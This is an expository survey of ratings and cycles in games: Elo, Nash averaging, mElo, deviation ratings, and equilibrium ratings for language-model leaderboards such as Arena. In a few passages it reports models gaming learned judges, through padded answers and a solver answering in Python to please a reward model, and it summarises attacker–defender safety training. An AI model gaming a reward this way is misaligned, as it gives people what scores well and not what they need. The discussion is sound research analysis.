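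The width is measured by finding the equilibrium of all the strategies, grouping together those it uses, removing that group, and repeating with the rest. A group with one strategy contains no cycle, while a large group means that many styles counter one another. If a training population includes an entire group, any new agent that beats every member must belong to a higher group. The population therefore needs to be about as large as the largest group it has to pass through. An agent that starts from human data begins in a higher group, where a smaller population may be enough.

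Czarnecki and colleagues prove that the middle can be extremely wide. Two players can use their early moves to signal which strategy each is following, then look up in an agreed list who should win and play accordingly. The list can contain any cycle. In Go, this gives a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. No sensible person would play this way, so the proof shows that the rules allow such cycles but gives little evidence about which cycles would arise in training.

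Their experiments, which are closer to real play, used about 1,000 agents for each of several games. They created these mostly by varying how far ahead a search program looked, and added some that tried to lose. The results had the predicted shape in games such as tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on a tiny board, but not in Colonel Blotto, where the groups kept growing as skill increased. They also ran a simulation that repeatedly replaced the oldest member of a population with an agent that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled, while sufficiently large ones nearly always reached the best strategies. In a purely cyclic game, no population size prevented cycling.

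### Cycles in human chess and Xiangqi

People may not play like search programs, so Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the same shape in human games. They collected over a billion records from two chess websites and sampled up to 120,000 games a month from the larger one. They grouped players into narrow rating bands, built a table of results between bands, and counted cycles of three bands. In every year they studied, cycles were most common at ratings of about 1300 to 1700. In simulations based on these tables, populations of 50 or more bands reached the strongest bands.

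This evidence is weaker than one would expect from the number of games. Each "strategy" is a rating band that combines many people with different styles, so a cycle between bands does not identify styles that counter one another. When players from two bands had never met, Sanjaya and colleagues filled in the result that Elo predicts, and Elo predictions cannot form a cycle. These gaps are probably most common at very low and very high ratings, where there are few players. In the middle, neighbouring bands are nearly equal in strength, so chance results can create cycles. Together, these effects would produce a spinning top even if chess had no real cycles. Most players are rated between 1300 and 1700, so many would be found there even without the cycles that Sanjaya and colleagues suggest may keep them stuck.

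Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *JiangJun*, report the same shape in over 10,000 human games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, with the cycles again at middling ratings. They also found cycles among saved versions of a program trained by self-play, which is more direct evidence that training can cycle. Their program, JiangJun, combines PSRO with a search through possible moves. It won more than 85 percent of the time against a program trained in the style of AlphaZero, which learns by playing against its own latest version. An opponent trained to beat JiangJun won 8.4 percent of its games, while one trained to beat the AlphaZero-style program won 25.5 percent. These figures are lower limits on the two programs' weaknesses, because a better-trained opponent might win more often against either.

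### When a judge decides who wins

Because the rules of StarCraft determine the winner, an exploiter that finds a strange way to win has found a real weakness, and the main agent improves by fixing it. In a preference game, a judge picks the winner, so the exploiter may have found a weakness in the judge instead. In the padding example from the previous section, the judge prefers the padded answer, although people prefer the concise one. A pool that contains every past version does not help, because the padded answer beats the concise ones in the pool too. An exploiter trained against the padded model would learn to write even longer answers, and the main model would learn to match them. Exploiters could therefore make a model learn the judge's mistakes faster.

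StarCraft also lets an agent scout its opponent and adapt, so a single agent can learn to counter many strategies. A language model can't do this because it must answer without seeing the other answer. In the three-answer cycle, its best worst-case result is 50 percent, which it gets by mixing the three answers evenly. A figure like AlphaStar's 71 percent is possible only if the judge prefers the new answers to all the old ones.

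This limitation means that a pool needs less computation and storage. A developer has to run an old StarCraft agent to play against it, but an old language model's answers to a fixed set of prompts never change, so they can be saved and reused. Saved copies of a large model soon fill many terabytes, but the answers of 900 versions to 60,000 prompts, at 3,000 characters each, would fill about 160 gigabytes. The developer would need the old models again only for new prompts or longer conversations.

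Whether cycles would fade as language models improve depends on the task and the judge. In chess, cycles must disappear at the very top, because a perfect player never loses overall in a pair of games played once with each colour. In a preference game, they can persist. If A, B and C each scored 0.1 higher on accuracy, clarity and brevity, a judge who counts criteria would still prefer them in a cycle. The cycle would break if one answer could be best on every criterion. But if improving on one criterion means doing worse on another, the answers resemble strategies in Colonel Blotto. A, B and C each have 1.8 points divided among the three criteria, and the answer that wins more criteria is preferred. Czarnecki and colleagues found that cycling in Blotto was greatest among the strongest strategies.

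Cycles should therefore fade on questions with a correct answer that the judge can recognise, but they may persist where good answers must balance thoroughness and brevity. If the answers become too good for the judge to tell apart, its verdicts will depend more on chance and style. Xu's team measured how cycles depend on the gaps between competitors, not on how good the competitors are, so their results do not settle the question.

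### Opponents in language-model training

Recent work with language models has borrowed the idea of competing agents more than that of a pool. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) had one 3-billion-parameter model play two roles. The challenger wrote prompts meant to earn the solver low rewards, and the solver tried to answer them well. On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4o as the judge, the trained model beat the original 40.6 percent of the time. A model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on existing prompts beat the original 40.9 percent of the time. Both figures are gains, because ties were counted separately and the baseline for two equal models was one third.

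With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most prompts in Python code, even when that was clearly unhelpful. Kuba and colleagues solved this by adding the original model's score for the quality of the exchange. A pool of past opponents would not have helped if the reward model scored Python highly whatever the opponent did.

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, trained two separate models together. An attacker rewords requests to mislead a defender, which has to help with harmless requests and steer harmful ones towards safe information. A judge compares pairs of answers. The attacker earns rewards when the defender mistakes a harmful request for a harmless one, or the reverse. The game is deliberately not zero-sum, because an attacker that gained whenever the defender did badly could win by making it produce gibberish. With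 Qwen2.5-7B, this training made the defender noticeably harder to mislead and preserved or improved its accuracy on ordinary tasks.

The two models generate their training examples from running averages of their parameters, and Paulus and colleagues report that these slightly older samples make training more stable. But a running average is a single policy that mostly reflects recent versions, and it does not preserve old opponents as AlphaStar's league does. The experiment therefore does not show whether the defender would forget how to handle earlier attacks.

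Two experiments from earlier sections come closer to testing whether it helps to reuse material from earlier in training, and their results are mixed. The question-writing system of Li, He and colleagues kept improving for longer when it had a memory of old questions. In the summarisation tests by Munos and colleagues, however, training against a running average of past parameters did not visibly outperform pure self-play. Training against a pool of separate opponents might give different results.

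## What does Nash averaging measure that Elo does not?

Nash averaging measures how well a player does against the mixture of players that is hardest to beat, while Elo measures how well it does on average against the opponents it has met. The two methods agree when a single scale explains every result. When the results contain a cycle, Elo can predict the wrong winner, and adding a copy of a player can change its ranking of the others. Nash averaging avoids both faults, but it often produces a tie at the top, and a tiny change in one win rate can lower a player's rank a lot.

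### Elo's two faults

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proposed Nash averaging to address two faults in Elo, both of which come from how Elo updates ratings. After each match, a player's rating changes by a fixed number, usually 16 or 32, times the difference between the result and the predicted win probability. If that number is 32, a player with a predicted 75 percent chance of winning gains 8 points for a win and loses 24 for a defeat. Over many matches, the ratings settle where each player's predicted number of wins equals its actual number.

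Elo therefore fits each player's total score but can be wrong about every pairing. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, equal ratings give the right totals but predict none of the individual results.

The second fault is that the totals depend on who is in the pool. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90 percent of the time. (The cycle in earlier sections runs in the opposite direction.) All three have the same rating. If a second copy of C joins the pool, B gains an opponent it usually beats and A gains one it usually loses to. B's rating rises to 72 points above C's and A's falls to 72 below C's, although nobody plays any differently. Balduzzi and colleagues give 63, but the predicted and actual total wins match at 72.

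As more copies of C are added, B's lead over A approaches 763 points. Elo then gives B a 99 percent chance of beating A, even though A wins 90 percent of their matches. Playing extra matches against C has the same effect as copying it, so an uneven schedule can also distort the ratings.

Copies of a player can distort Elo's predictions even without a cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55 percent of the time, B beats C 52 percent of the time, and A beats C 90 percent of the time. With one copy of each player, Elo predicts that A beats C about 78 percent of the time. With ten copies of B, the prediction falls to about 63 percent. Near-copies are common in machine learning, where a pool often contains many saved versions of one system.

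### Splitting a table into a ranking and a cycle

To separate what Elo can represent from what it can't, Balduzzi and colleagues convert each win rate $p_{ij}$ into log-odds:

$$A_{ij} = \ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}.$$

On the log-odds scale, a win rate of 50 percent becomes 0, 73 percent becomes 1, and 90 percent becomes 2.2. Swapping the two players changes only the sign. Elo's prediction on this scale is the difference between the two players' ratings.

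The Hodge decomposition then calculates the transitive and cyclic parts introduced in the section on leagues. With $n$ players,

$$A_{ij} = (r_i - r_j) + C_{ij}, \qquad r_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j A_{ij}.$$

The number $r_i$ is player $i$'s average log-odds against the whole pool, counting zero against itself. The difference $r_i - r_j$ is the transitive part of the log-odds between players $i$ and $j$, and the remainder, $C_{ij}$, is the cyclic part. The mathematics comes from the study of flows, where the transitive part is like water running downhill and the cyclic part is like water going round in loops.

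The uneven cycle from the section on populations makes a good test. The log-odds are 2.20 for B against A, 0.85 for A against C and 0.41 for C against B, and the averages are

- A: $(-2.20 + 0.85)/3 = -0.45$
- B: $(2.20 - 0.41)/3 = 0.60$
- C: $(0.41 - 0.85)/3 = -0.15$

| Pairing | Win rate | Log-odds | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B against A | 90% | 2.20 | 1.05 | 1.15 |
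| A against C | 70% | 0.85 | −0.30 | 1.15 |
| C against B | 60% | 0.41 | −0.74 | 1.15 |

With three players, the cyclic part is a single number, the sum of the log-odds around the cycle divided by three. The transitive part ranks the players B, C, A. Used alone, it would pick the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings, by favouring C over A and B over C.

Elo is exactly right when the cyclic part is zero, that is, when the log-odds around every set of three players add up to zero. This is the earlier rule that odds must multiply along a chain, written in logarithms. The averages $r_i$ are then the Elo ratings, apart from the choice of units. When the cyclic part isn't zero, the averages and the Elo ratings can differ somewhat, because Elo matches total wins rather than average log-odds.

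### Adding a cyclic term to Elo

One remedy is to keep the rating and give each player two more numbers, $x_i$ and $y_i$. The predicted log-odds become

$$r_i - r_j + (x_i y_j - y_i x_j).$$

Balduzzi and colleagues call this multidimensional Elo, or mElo. Like the hybrid judge in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, it combines an ordinary score with a term that can represent a cycle. Larger pools may need more than one such pair of numbers.

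They tried the simplest version on published results for seven variants of DeepMind's AlphaGo and an older Go program, Zen. Three of these eight programs form a cycle: Zen, an AlphaGo variant with a value network, which estimates who is winning, and an AlphaGo variant with a policy network, which proposes moves.

| Pairing | Actual win rate | Elo | mElo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value variant against policy variant | 70% | 41% | 72% |
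| Policy variant against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value variant | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo picks the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings, and mElo picks all three correctly. Across the eight programs, mElo's total squared error was 83 percent lower than Elo's. This good fit is not surprising, because mElo has 24 parameters to fit only 28 pairings, although some of the parameters are redundant. The comparison also appears to use the same results that the ratings were fitted to.

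Predicting new games is harder. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested the Bradley-Terry model on eight sets of real results, including chess, tennis and StarCraft, and rejected it on every one. But when they predicted each game from the games before it, plain Elo did better than a multidimensional version on Renju, tennis, Scrabble and StarCraft. Players in those games had about 40 to 200 results each, too few to estimate the extra parameters well. The multidimensional version did better on Hearthstone, a card game, where the data covered only 27 types of deck with an average of over 4,600 games each. A cyclic term is therefore useful for prediction only when each player or deck has many results.

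Even a perfect mElo would not identify the best player. Marris, Lanctot and colleagues (2022) point out in *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* that it gives each player a list of numbers rather than a single rating. Lanctot and colleagues add that copies of a player can distort mElo too.

### Rating players against the equilibrium

Nash averaging takes the whole table of log-odds, including the cyclic part, and produces one number per player. It has four steps:

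1. Convert the win rates into log-odds. A win rate of 100 percent has infinite log-odds, so it needs a cap, such as 99 percent.
2. Treat the table as a game between two managers. Each manager chooses a mixture of players, and the payoff is the average log-odds of one manager's player beating the other's.
3. Find the equilibrium mixture, which no other mixture beats on average. If there are several, take the one with the greatest entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, which is the most evenly spread.
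4. Rate each player by its average log-odds against that mixture.

If $p^*_j$ is player $j$'s share of the mixture, player $i$'s rating is

$$n_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,p^*_j.$$

The third step always gives a single answer, because two different equilibria cannot both have the highest entropy. Any blend of two equilibria in this game is also an equilibrium, and its entropy is higher than the average of theirs.

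No player beats the equilibrium mixture, so no rating is above zero. Every player in the mixture is rated exactly zero, because the mixture breaks even against itself, and if one member were below zero, another would have to be above zero. Players outside the mixture can be rated below zero.

In the uneven cycle, all three players are in the mixture, so each has a rating of zero. B's lead in the transitive part disappears because the mixture consists mostly of C, which beats B. C's share is 64 percent with log-odds, compared with 57 percent with win rates. It is larger because it depends on how heavily B beats A, and log-odds give more weight to one-sided results.

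When Elo fits the table exactly, the equilibrium is the top player alone, or an even mix of the top players if several tie. Each player's Nash rating is then its Elo rating minus the top player's, so both methods give the same rating differences between players. When the table is purely cyclic, with every player's average at zero, the equilibrium is an even mix of the whole pool and all players have the same Nash rating. For tables between these two cases, the equilibrium has no simple formula, but linear programming can find it.

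This mixture is the maximal lottery of voting theory, except that it uses log-odds in place of winning margins. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) traces the maximal lottery back to Kreweras in 1965. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that the mixture is also the target of Nash learning from human feedback with one prompt and no penalty. Nash averaging measures players against the mixture that this training is meant to produce.

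### Entering a player twice

Balduzzi and colleagues show the effect of copies with a stronger version of the A, B, C cycle in which each win has log-odds of 4.6, or 99 percent. Each player's average log-odds are zero. After someone adds a copy of C, the uniform averages are

- A: $(4.6 - 4.6 - 4.6)/4 = -1.15$
- B: $(-4.6 + 4.6 + 4.6)/4 = 1.15$
- each copy of C: $(4.6 - 4.6)/4 = 0$

B now seems the best player and A the worst. But the equilibrium mixture still gives A and B a third each, and the two copies of C share the remaining third. Any split of that third would be an equilibrium, and the maximum-entropy rule splits it equally. All the Nash ratings stay at zero.

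In practice, two copies rarely have identical results, because win rates are estimates. If their results differ slightly, the equilibrium usually gives one copy a share of nearly a third and the other nothing. Each copy's share then depends on chance, but the ratings barely change, since the excluded copy's rating is just below zero. The ratings are therefore a better guide than the shares when a pool contains many similar versions.

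### When a small change moves a rating

Not every small change is so harmless. Balduzzi and colleagues combine a cycle with a ranking and vary the strength of the ranking, $\varepsilon$. In the cycle, player 1 beats player 2, player 2 beats player 3 and player 3 beats player 1, each with log-odds of 1. The ranking puts player 1 one point above player 2 and two points above player 3. Adding $\varepsilon$ times the ranking to the cycle gives

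$$A_{12} = 1+\varepsilon, \qquad A_{23} = 1+\varepsilon, \qquad A_{31} = 1-2\varepsilon.$$

As in the populations of animals, each player's share of the equilibrium is proportional to the winning margin between the other two:

$$p^* = \left(\frac{1+\varepsilon}{3},\ \frac{1-2\varepsilon}{3},\ \frac{1+\varepsilon}{3}\right) \quad\text{for } 0 \le \varepsilon \le \tfrac12.$$

At $\varepsilon = 0$, the three players have equal shares of the mixture. As the ranking gets stronger, player 2's share shrinks, and at $\varepsilon = \tfrac12$ players 1 and 3 have half each. Above that point, player 1 beats both others, and the mixture jumps to player 1 alone.

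The ratings jump too. Up to $\varepsilon = \tfrac12$, all three players are at zero. Just above it, player 1 is still at zero and player 3 is only slightly lower, but player 2 drops to $-1.5$, which is about 260 Elo points. Player 2's own results have hardly changed, since it still loses to player 1 and beats player 3, each 82 percent of the time. The only difference is that player 1 now narrowly beats player 3 instead of narrowly losing, so the equilibrium mix that players are rated against no longer includes player 3, the opponent that player 2 beats.

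This makes the ratings unreliable when a crucial pairing is close. Suppose player 1's true win rate against player 3 is 51 percent. In a tournament with 1,000 games per pair, the measured rate would still be below 50 percent about a quarter of the time. Nash averaging would rate all three players equally in those tournaments, and in nearly all the others it would put player 2 about 260 points behind. Elo ratings would change only slightly from one tournament to the next.

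Balduzzi and colleagues do prove a weaker kind of stability. If every log-odds in the table is within some amount of its true value, the mixture calculated from that table cannot lose by more than that amount on average. An error of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points of win probability when two players are evenly matched. A noisy table can therefore give a mixture that is hard to beat but a poor guide to the individual players. Anyone who reports Nash ratings should recalculate them on resampled results to see which ones stay about the same.

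The same jump can occur when the win rates are exact but the mix of judges changes. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which English-speaking users rank three models 1, 2, 3, while Spanish-speaking users prefer them in a cycle. Within each group, the preferred model in any pair wins 80 percent of the time. If 49 percent of the votes come from English speakers, models 1 and 3 each get 49.5 percent of the mixture. At 51 percent, model 1 gets all of it. Khalaf and colleagues propose choosing the mixture with the best worst-case result over a range of plausible groups of voters.

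### Atari games as opponents

Nash averaging can also rate agents on a set of tasks. One player chooses a mixture of agents to maximize the average score, and the other chooses a mixture of tasks to minimize it. An agent's rating is its average score on the equilibrium mixture of tasks. Adding a copy of a task doesn't change these ratings, whereas an ordinary average would count the task twice.

Balduzzi and colleagues applied Nash averaging to published scores for 20 agents on 54 Atari games, after rescaling each game's scores to run from 0 to 1. The agents included a human player and a program that pressed buttons at random. The human ranked eighth by plain average, with 0.47 to the best program's 0.76, but tied for first with four programs under Nash averaging, at 0.35.

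Nash averaging put all the weight on only five games, which were Double Dunk, Centipede, Private Eye, Asterix and Montezuma's Revenge. In Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge, the average score across all the agents was below 0.08. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that programs had not yet surpassed people at Atari, and only seemed to have done so because the collection contained too many games that suited programs. That conclusion was about the programs of 2018. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 outperformed the human benchmark.

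The human's tie depends on assuming that an opponent chooses the games. Nash averaging measures how an agent would do under that assumption, and it ignores the 49 games that such an opponent would leave out. For someone who wants a program for a typical Atari game, the plain average is a better guide, and several programs were clearly ahead on it. Balduzzi and colleagues call Nash "a harsh master" and acknowledge that it prevents users from choosing the weights, though users may have good reasons to care about some tasks more than others.

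They also admit that the ratings depend on the pool, since which games matter depends on the agents and vice versa. Adding copies of existing players doesn't change the ratings, but adding a player with new strengths can change them completely. Lanctot and colleagues applied Nash averaging to eight Atari agents and found a four-way tie, decided by four of the 54 games. After they added a human player and a random one, they found a different four-way tie, and three of the four deciding games had changed.

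Some of this dependence is reasonable, since the best player in a pool should lose its lead when a newcomer completes a cycle. But a Nash rating applies only to one pool, so comparing ratings from two different pools is risky. The ratings also depend on how scores are scaled. Lanctot and colleagues note that with raw scores, the equilibrium would put all its weight on a skiing game, only because that game's scores are large negative numbers.

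Finally, Nash averaging produces ties at the top by design, since every member of the mixture gets the same rating. Marris and colleagues consider this a strength, because players who beat one another in a cycle shouldn't be ranked. In the Atari results, though, the tied agents had quite different average scores, and the rating doesn't help a user who has to choose one of them. The method is also limited to two-player zero-sum games, as *Deviation Ratings* points out, but preference games meet that condition.

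### Transitive games that Elo still gets wrong

Elo's poor fit to real games may have less to do with cycles than the Go example suggests. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023) argue in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* that many games have a consistent order of players but win rates that don't fit Elo's scale. Elo requires the log-odds of winning to add up along a chain of players, which is a much stronger condition than having no cycle.

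Their main example has three players. Player 1 beats both of the others with probability $\gamma$, and player 2 beats player 3 with probability $\delta$. If each pair plays equally often, Elo ranks players by their average win rate, so it puts player 2 first whenever

$$(1-\gamma) + \delta > 2\gamma, \quad\text{or}\quad \delta > 3\gamma - 1.$$

If every pair plays equally often and player 1 beats both player 2 and player 3 in 60 percent of games, Elo wrongly ranks player 2 above player 1 when player 2 beats player 3 more than 80 percent of the time.

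The earlier answers X, Y and Z belong to this family. X is preferred to each of the others 51 percent of the time, and Y is preferred to Z 99 percent of the time. The Hodge decomposition gives them a cyclic part of 1.53, larger than the 1.15 for the cycle of A, B and C, even though the order of X, Y and Z is consistent. The term "cyclic part" is therefore misleading, because a large cyclic part means only that a single additive scale fits badly. To find out whether there is a cycle, one has to check the win rates themselves.

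Bertrand and colleagues propose giving each player two numbers, a strength $u$ and a consistency $v$. When the main pattern in the results is transitive, the predicted log-odds are

$$v_i v_j (u_i - u_j).$$

The stronger player is always the favourite, and consistency determines how large its advantage is for a given difference in strength. For example, X could have strength 1 and consistency 0.013, Y strength 0 and consistency 3.0, and Z strength −1 and consistency 1.5. These numbers reproduce all three preferences. X is the strongest, but its low consistency keeps all its comparisons close to even.

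On held-out results, this rating predicted win rates better on average than mElo did, with fewer numbers per player. The paper also applied it to 4.7 million online chess games between strong players and 1.7 million StarCraft games. The largest component of the chess results was fully transitive among pairs of players with more than 80 games against each other. In StarCraft, that component was less transitive, even among pairs with more than 200 games. Both games could still contain smaller cycles, because these findings describe only the largest component.

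Vadori and Savani (2023), in *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating*, construct transitive games in which the new rating's main component puts players in the wrong order, and show that mElo's transitive part can do the same. They also show that Elo can be made to give the right order by shrinking all the wins to nearly the same small margin before fitting the ratings, and reversing the shrinking afterwards. With equal margins, Elo ranks players by how many opponents they beat, so it correctly places X, who beats two, above Y, who beats one, and Y above Z, who beats none.

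Nash averaging also puts X first, because X beats all the others, so the equilibrium consists of X alone. But it gives Y and Z the same rating, just below zero, because each loses to X by the same narrow margin. Y's 99 percent win rate against Z does not affect the ratings. Lanctot and colleagues get a full ranking by repeatedly finding the equilibrium mixture and removing it, using winning margins instead of log-odds. Czarnecki and colleagues used the same kind of repeated removal to group strategies by skill. Here, it ranks X first, Y second and Z third.

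## Do equilibrium ratings suit language models better than Elo?

Equilibrium ratings protect a leaderboard against duplicated prompts and models better than Elo does, but they do not correct for biased voters or companies that publish only their best results. They also need data that public leaderboards do not usually collect. On undistorted data, they rank language models in nearly the same order as Elo. Arena, the main public leaderboard, still uses the Bradley-Terry model, which remains a reasonable choice for a general ranking.

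### The prompt as a third player

The result of a match between two language models depends partly on the prompt. One model may write better code and the other better summaries, so a leaderboard that averages over prompts depends on which prompts people send.

Nash averaging can include prompts by letting an opponent choose the tasks, but that opponent favors tasks on which the models do badly. Lanctot and colleagues tried this on AgentBench, which has eight tasks for language models acting as agents. GPT-4 came first on seven of them, but the equilibrium put 86.5 percent of the weight on the eighth, online shopping, and the rest on household chores, which left GPT-4 tied with GPT-3.5-turbo.

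Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, give the prompts a different aim. In their game, one player chooses a prompt and two others, the king and the rebel, each choose a model. A judge compares the two models' answers and gives a verdict $v$, from −1 if the rebel's model clearly wins to 1 if the king's does. The payoffs are:

- king: $v$
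- rebel: $-v$, or −1 if it chose the same model as the king
- prompt player: $|v|$

The prompt player therefore looks for prompts that separate the two models, whichever one wins. The penalty for copying the king stops both players from settling on the same model, in which case no prompt could separate them.

A model's rating is its regret, meaning how much the king would gain by switching to it while the other players' choices stay the same:

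$$\text{rating}(m) = u_{\text{king}}(m, x_{\text{others}}) - u_{\text{king}}(x).$$

Here $x$ is the equilibrium and $u_{\text{king}}$ is the king's average payoff. No player can gain by switching strategies at an equilibrium, so the highest possible rating is zero, as in Nash averaging.

### Choosing one equilibrium

The three payoffs do not add up to zero, so the game lacks the guarantees of a two-player zero-sum game. It can have many equilibria with different ratings, and the definition of an equilibrium does not determine which one to use. For example, everyone driving on the left and everyone driving on the right are both equilibria. In the worst case, finding even one equilibrium takes impractically long.

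With 17 real models and 500 prompts, Liu, Gemp and colleagues found 80 equilibria in which every player makes a single fixed choice. In one, the prompt player chooses a request for a Python tool and the king chooses Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beats every other model on that prompt. The king and the prompt player already have the highest possible payoff, and the rebel loses whatever it chooses, so no player can gain by changing its choice. Another of the 80 ranks the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash first or joint first because of one prompt. The team also calculated 128 equilibria with mixed choices, each giving different ratings.

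One way to select an equilibrium is to start with every player choosing each option with equal probability, then gradually make the players favour their better options more strongly. This process leads to a particular equilibrium, but duplicate options can change its starting point. If the prompts are A, B and an exact copy of B, then B and its copy together start with two thirds of the weight.

They therefore replace the usual entropy, which is highest for an even choice, with an "affinity entropy" that takes account of how similar the options are. In the version they used, the three prompts give

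$$H = 1 - x_A^2 - (x_B + x_{B'})^2,$$

where $x_A$, $x_B$ and $x_{B'}$ are the prompts' probabilities. The two copies enter only through their sum, so the entropy is highest when A has half the weight and the copies share the other half. Starting from there, the path leads to the same ratings as before the copying.

This protection is complete only for exact copies. With the team's settings, two prompts count as almost completely different if their payoffs typically differ by 0.01, and rewording a prompt could easily change the verdicts by more than that. In a mild test, the team added up to 1,000 near-copies with random changes of at most 0.01, and the rankings changed only slightly.

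They also tried a coarse correlated equilibrium. A referee draws the prompt and both models together, and no player would do better on average by ignoring the referee and always making the same choice. This equilibrium is much easier to compute, and the affinity entropy again helps select one.

### When developers chase the rating

Liu, Gemp and colleagues simulated how each rating might influence the development of new models. Each simulated model has a level for each of several skills, and each prompt tests a mixture of those skills. In every round, a developer adds a model that immediately ranks first.

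Over 32 trials, the models' skills became steadily less varied under Elo. If the prompts are on average 50 percent coding, 30 percent writing and 20 percent mathematics, one extra point of coding skill raises a model's average result by 0.5, while a point of mathematics raises it by only 0.2, so improving at coding raises its rating fastest. The skills narrowed more when the simulation also added, in each round, whichever of 64 new prompts best separated the models on average. Under equilibrium ratings, the skills stayed varied, because once the top models are all good at coding, coding prompts no longer separate them and the ratings give more weight to prompts that do.

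The two methods differ only in how they weight prompts, and this advantage does not depend on cycles. In the simulation, a model's result on any fixed mixture of prompts is its score minus its opponent's, so a single ranking explains every result. The narrowing is harmful only if the most common prompts are a poor guide to what people need. If half of all users want help with coding, a developer who concentrates on coding serves them well.

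### Seventeen models and one judge

For the test on real models, the team had Gemini 1.5 Pro compare every pair of 17 models eight times on each Arena-Hard prompt, four times in each order. This produced 544,000 verdicts.

Without duplicate prompts, the equilibrium rankings were close to the Elo ranking, with a few models moving one or two places. Gemini 1.5 Pro came first. The team then added copies of prompts on which that model did badly. With 250 extra prompts, it fell well down the Elo ranking, but it stayed first under both kinds of equilibrium rating even with 500. When the team selected the equilibria with ordinary entropy instead, adding copies could change the rankings.

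The judge and the winner were the same model. Liu, Gemp and colleagues warn that the judge may favour its own answers and that the ranking should not be treated as objective. An equilibrium rating would preserve any such bias because it accepts the judge's decisions as they are. In this experiment, it protected the winner from prompts chosen to lower its rank, which shows that the method resists copying but not that the ranking is right.

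The coarse correlated equilibrium put Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo in a tie, while the other equilibrium ranked them separately, so the choice of equilibrium affects the order at the top even when the verdicts are the same. A few prompts that separate the strongest models had most of the influence on the ratings, so a misjudged answer to one of them matters more than it would in an average over prompts.

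### Voting methods and deviation ratings

Lanctot and colleagues avoid equilibria over prompts by treating each task or prompt as a voter that ranks the models. Of the voting rules they compare, only maximal lotteries have all three of these properties: a model that beats every other model in pairwise votes always wins, adding near-copies of a model does not change the outcome, and if two sets of tasks agree on a winner, the combined set picks the same winner. No voting rule that always names a definite winner can have both the first and third properties.

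Unlike Nash averaging, maximal lotteries only count which model did better on each task, so tasks do not need a common scale. The evaluator also decides how much each task counts. But a copied prompt then counts as an extra vote, which Liu, Gemp and colleagues consider unsuitable for a site where anyone can submit prompts. Lanctot and colleagues see it as an advantage, because some tasks matter more than others. Whether repeats should count depends largely on why the prompt is common. If a thousand people ask for help with the same kind of email, that is evidence of what people want, but the table of results would look the same if one person had sent the prompt a thousand times.

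*Deviation ratings*, from the paper of that name, extend Nash averaging to games with any number of players. The method finds a coarse correlated equilibrium that minimises the highest regret of any option, fixes the ratings of the options with that regret, and repeats for the rest. Several equilibria may qualify, but they all give the same ratings. Each step is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly.

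*Deviation Ratings* applies the method to LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B tie for first place, each because of a different strength. For instance, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is good at generating code and Gemini 1.5 Pro at summarising. The tie helps a developer who wants to know which skills still separate the best models, but not someone who has to pick one for general use.

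In a two-player zero-sum game, deviation ratings differ from Nash averages only by a constant, so they can also jump when a close pairing reverses, as in the example where one player fell by 260 Elo points. The table compares the main options, including ranked pairs, a voting rule that accepts the largest majorities first and ignores any that would complete a cycle.

| Method | Copied models | Copied prompts | Cycles | Order from noisy data |
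|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry on a full tournament | can shift ratings | can shift ratings | cannot represent them | changes gradually |
| Ranked pairs | no effect | count as extra votes | breaks them | can flip at a close majority |
| Maximal lotteries | no effect | count as extra votes | winners can share first place | can jump at a close majority |
| Liu, Gemp and colleagues | no effect if exact | no effect if exact | takes them into account | can change with the equilibrium |
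| Deviation ratings | no effect if exact | no effect if exact | can give ties | can jump at a close pairing |

None of the methods that resist copying guarantees a stable order from noisy data, but some simple voting rules can predict well. Lanctot and colleagues used about 28,000 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player negotiation game, to predict the order of players in 3,000 others. Ranking players by how many opponents they beat gave fewer errors than Elo, while another voting rule, Borda, gave more.

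### Distortions on the main public leaderboard

On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, users write their own prompts and compare the answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models. Some of the team worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

Their main complaint was that companies could test several versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. They found that Meta tested 27 private versions in the month before it released Llama 4. They simulated this practice and report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place, but about 50 points from 20 in another.

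Arena replied that its own simulation gave an advantage of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and that even this disappears as new votes arrive. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note supporting the reply, argues that the larger estimates depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions vary.

A rough calculation explains most of the disagreement. A rating based on 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents has a standard error of about 6 points. If 50 versions are equally good, the highest rating will on average be about 2.25 standard errors, or 14 points, too high, which is close to Arena's figure. A gain of 100 points from 10 versions would require their ratings to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, far more than chance would produce with that many votes, so most of the gain would come from real differences in how much voters like each version.

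Arena sees no harm in this because it thinks a benchmark should help developers find their best model. But the version that Arena's voters like most may not be the best for other users. According to an Arena statement reproduced by Willison (2025), in April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 customised to appeal to human voters and did not make this clear enough. Arena then added the publicly released version separately.

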